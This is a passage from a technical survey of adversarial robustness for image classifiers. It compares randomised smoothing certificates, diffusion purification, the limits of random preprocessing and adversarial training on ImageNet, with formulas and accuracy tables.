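Räber and colleagues ran a longer attack on a much weaker diffusion defence with only nine denoising steps. Their first attempt used a trained network as a stand-in for the purifier. It failed, probably because the stand-in couldn't reproduce the variation between the purifier's outputs. They then ran PGD for 100 iterations, which lowered their estimate of worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. This took two days on two A100 processors, at 16 images per processor per day, so the sample was probably 64 images, nine of them still classified correctly. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 25%.

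## What can be proved, and how trained robustness compares

Each robustness figure so far was measured against a particular attack, and a better attack could lower it. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image before classification, as several of the broken defences did, but it comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size. Adversarial training, the other main alternative to preprocessing, changes the network's weights rather than the image and has no such proof.

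### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and turn it into a new one, g. For an image x, g returns the category that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x+\eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f gives category A with probability at least p_A, and every other category with probability at most p_B. The theorem states that g also gives A to x + δ for every perturbation δ whose L2 length is below

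$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Take two categories, A and B, and suppose that f answers A on 90% of the noisy copies of x. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Only positions along the direction of δ matter, because the noise in all other directions stays the same. The move favours the points furthest along δ, so the classifier that loses the most votes is one that answers B beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 1.28σ and A everywhere else. For this classifier, the probability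 of A after the move is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share of votes for A from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50% at worst. These limits hold for any classifier f, so hidden gradients can't make the guarantee look better than it is. They also hold however the attacker found δ, so they cover IGSM, EOT and future attacks.

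Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image and used a cautious lower bound for p_A, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a vote over 100 copies without a certificate. An attacker who stays within the radius can still make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

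### Why the guarantee is weak against sign attacks

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A perturbation that changes each of them by the same amount a has an L2 length of a × √150,528, or about 388a. The certified radius of 0.64 therefore covers such a perturbation only up to 0.42/255 per value. Image files store whole grey levels, so a saved perturbation that changes every value must change each by at least 1/255, which puts it outside the radius. If every value changes by the usual budget of 4/255, the length is 6.1, almost ten times the radius.

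The images within an L∞ budget form a cube around the original, and sign attacks move towards its corners, the points furthest from the centre in L2 distance. A proof of robustness within an L2 ball covers those corners only if the ball is very large.

Making the radius that large is impractical with this method. With σ = 1, a radius of 6.1 would require f to be wrong on at most about 6 in 10 billion noisy copies, and confirming this would take about 12 billion copies. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius than this method gives, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same shares would change its label. A proof that covers 4/255 would need more information about the classifier, or perhaps another kind of noise.

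Higher resolution doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ, but enlarging an image also lengthens a sign perturbation by about the same factor. For example, going from 56 to 224 pixels a side makes the perturbation four times as long and lets the image tolerate roughly four times as much noise, because averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter.

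An image without a certificate at 4/255 may still resist every attack of that size. The theorem doesn't establish whether it does, so researchers must again test robustness at these budgets by running attacks.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The classifier f has to recognise photographs under heavy noise (σ = 0.5 is about 128 grey levels), so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. Their system resembles DiffPure but removes the noise in a single step. They found that this gives a blurrier but mostly faithful image, while the full multi-step process adds sharp details that can change what the picture shows.

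Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed. Accuracy on clean images is in brackets. The second column shows how much each value in a 224 by 224 image would change if a change as large as the listed radius were spread equally over all values.

| L2 radius | Equal change per value | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method by 2022 | Diffusion denoiser |
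|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29% (57%) | 39.8% | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

These figures come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, who claim the best ImageNet results for radii up to 2. In their own table, however, specially trained networks do slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0. For radius 2.0, Cohen and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 57% at σ = 0.5 instead of 44%. That must be an error, because even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

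Some of the gain at small radii comes from the classifier rather than the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used a large transformer, trained on extra data, that reached 88.6% accuracy on clean images, far above a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, replacing their transformer with a network trained only on that dataset lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%.

Recent work mostly refines this design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors and reports new best results on ImageNet for L2 perturbations. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of the diffusion methods. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add random variation and so lower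 clean accuracy, which supports using a single step. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds on diffusion denoisers. The guarantees are still for L2 perturbations, and covering a full sign perturbation at 4/255 would require a radius about twice the largest in the table.

### A limit on random preprocessing

A smoothed classifier gets a larger certificate if its base classifier f predicts more consistently under noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random preprocessing without a certificate loses its protection as the classifier's predictions become more consistent under that randomness.

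Let F be the classifier and t_θ a random image change with settings θ. F is invariant to the change if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every } \theta$$

If a classifier F is fully invariant to the random preprocessing t_θ, its output is also unchanged on attacked images, so F(t_θ(x + δ)) = F(x + δ). Any perturbation that fools the undefended classifier then also fools the defended one. Random preprocessing can therefore protect only a classifier that isn't fully invariant to it. But such a classifier makes more mistakes on clean images, so developers retrain it on preprocessed images or take a majority vote, and both make it more invariant.

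Gao and colleagues proved a gradual version of this for a toy problem. Each "image" is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier guesses the category from its sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the boundary to allow for the shift, and voting averages out the randomness. Their formulas give the following figures for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the number by 0.5:

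| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random defence | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random defence, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random defence, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence helps at first but loses its benefit as clean accuracy recovers. The defence never improves plain accuracy under attack. It appears to help in the last column because it causes errors on many vulnerable cases before any attack, and the measure excludes those cases. This agrees with their conclusion that the "robustness" of such defences results from the errors they introduce.

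The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness appeared in tests on Imagenette with a ResNet-34, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and up to six of BaRT's image changes applied in sequence. Fine-tuning the network on preprocessed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Tests with Gaussian noise showed the same pattern. At σ of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often after it.

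Many older defences were not random enough to require EOT. The 2018 attack on random resizing used 30,000 gradient computations with EOT. Gao and colleagues got the same 100% success rate without it, using 200 steps and one random draw per step. Because each small step uses a new draw, the attack averages over many draws even without EOT.

The toy theorem covers only one-dimensional data and one family of defences. The more general argument requires the classifier to be invariant on attacked images as well as on photographs, so it doesn't apply to preprocessing that changes the labels of attacked images but not those of photographs. Gao and colleagues suggest such selective preprocessing as a way forward, and diffusion purification tries to achieve it. They add that fully understanding DiffPure's robustness would take substantial effort. Their experiments suggest that ordinary retraining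 doesn't produce this selectivity. They also accept that random preprocessing hinders an attacker who can send the system only a few queries.

Randomised smoothing is compatible with this limit. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, voting over noisy copies gives the same labels as the classifier itself, as in the last row of the toy example. The certified radius is then the distance to the boundary. Smoothing can improve on a deep network because the network's boundary is irregular, and a vote over a wide region can outweigh small pockets of wrong labels near the photograph.

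### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training in its usual form goes back to Mądry and colleagues. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it as a min-max problem, which for an L∞ budget is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta, y; w)\Bigr]$$

where w stands for the network's weights. The inner problem is the attacker's: find the perturbation that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is the trainer's: find weights that keep even this worst loss low. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs a short PGD attack on the current network and then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five attack steps of 2/255 for a budget of 4/255. With five attack passes and one training pass, each update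 costs about six times as much as in ordinary training.

The resulting network can be an ordinary one without randomness or rounding, so the attacker can compute its exact gradient. If training has worked, the attack fails even with this gradient, because the network misclassifies few or no images within the budget.

The success of adversarial training depends on using a strong attack to generate the training images. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a network trained on one-step FGSM images had almost no protection against IGSM.

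Researchers therefore test trained networks with several kinds of attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate results under AutoAttack, because the suite includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This is good evidence but not proof, since, as Cohen and colleagues note, such a test shows only that a particular attack found no adversarial image.

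### The best ImageNet figures and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary networks. The most robust of the 30 ImageNet models is a large Swin transformer with an extra step called MeanSparse. It labels 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The newest models in the catalogue date from 2024, so more robust models may exist now.

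MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This could weaken gradients much as rounding does, so the 62.12% deserves a little more caution than a result for a network without such a step. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested a ConvNeXt network without MeanSparse on 1,000 images and found 75.0% accuracy on clean images and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

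In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet, at 38.61%. The later test on 1,000 images gave 38.8% for what appears to be the same model. The close match is reassuring, because many preprocessing defences did much worse when other groups retested them. However, the retest used the same attack suite, so it confirms the measurement but doesn't rule out a better attack.

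Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.52 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Individual models ranged from a gain of 0.39 points to a loss of 20.51. The most robust model is 12.20 points less accurate than the best ordinary ImageNet network, which scores 91.0%. For some architectures, Bunzel's reference was a network trained with an older recipe, so the loss compared with today's best training is probably larger.

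The 62.12% is also far above the 42.2% of the best-documented purification defence, but the two systems use very different classifiers. WideResNet-50-2 allows a fairer comparison:

| Defence for WideResNet-50-2 | Clean images | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (Nie and colleagues) | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training (RobustBench model from 2024) | 69.6% | 42.4% |

With the same architecture, DiffPure and adversarial training perform about equally, so much of the 20-point gap probably comes from newer networks and better training. DiffPure's AutoAttack figure is less reliable, because the attack used approximate gradients through a random system, and stronger attacks later lowered DiffPure's accuracy on other networks. The adversarially trained network is also much faster than DiffPure because it needs only one pass per image.

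### Adding preprocessing to a trained network

In the 2017 contest, random resizing helped against attackers who didn't know about it. Most of the evidence suggests that preprocessing doesn't help against attackers who do know about it when the network has already been trained for robustness. In CIFAR-10 tests, Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend made such a network no more robust, and Lee and Kim found that diffusion purification made one less robust. Whether preprocessing helps such networks on ImageNet is less certain.

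Preprocessing may help an adversarially trained network less because perturbations for such networks are mostly low-frequency, as Yin and colleagues found. Compression, blur and denoising therefore remove less of the perturbation and still damage the photograph. The network may also do worse on preprocessed images because it didn't see any during training.

Image changes can be more useful during training. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) trained networks on perturbations designed to survive random image changes, but this improved robustness by only 1.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Adversarial training has a firmer benefit when combined with smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, adversarially training the smoothed classifier itself raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius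 of 0.5 from 49% with the original smoothing method to 56%. Unlike the other gains from combining image changes with adversarial training, this one is guaranteed against informed attackers, but only for L2 perturbations far smaller than a full sign attack at 4/255.
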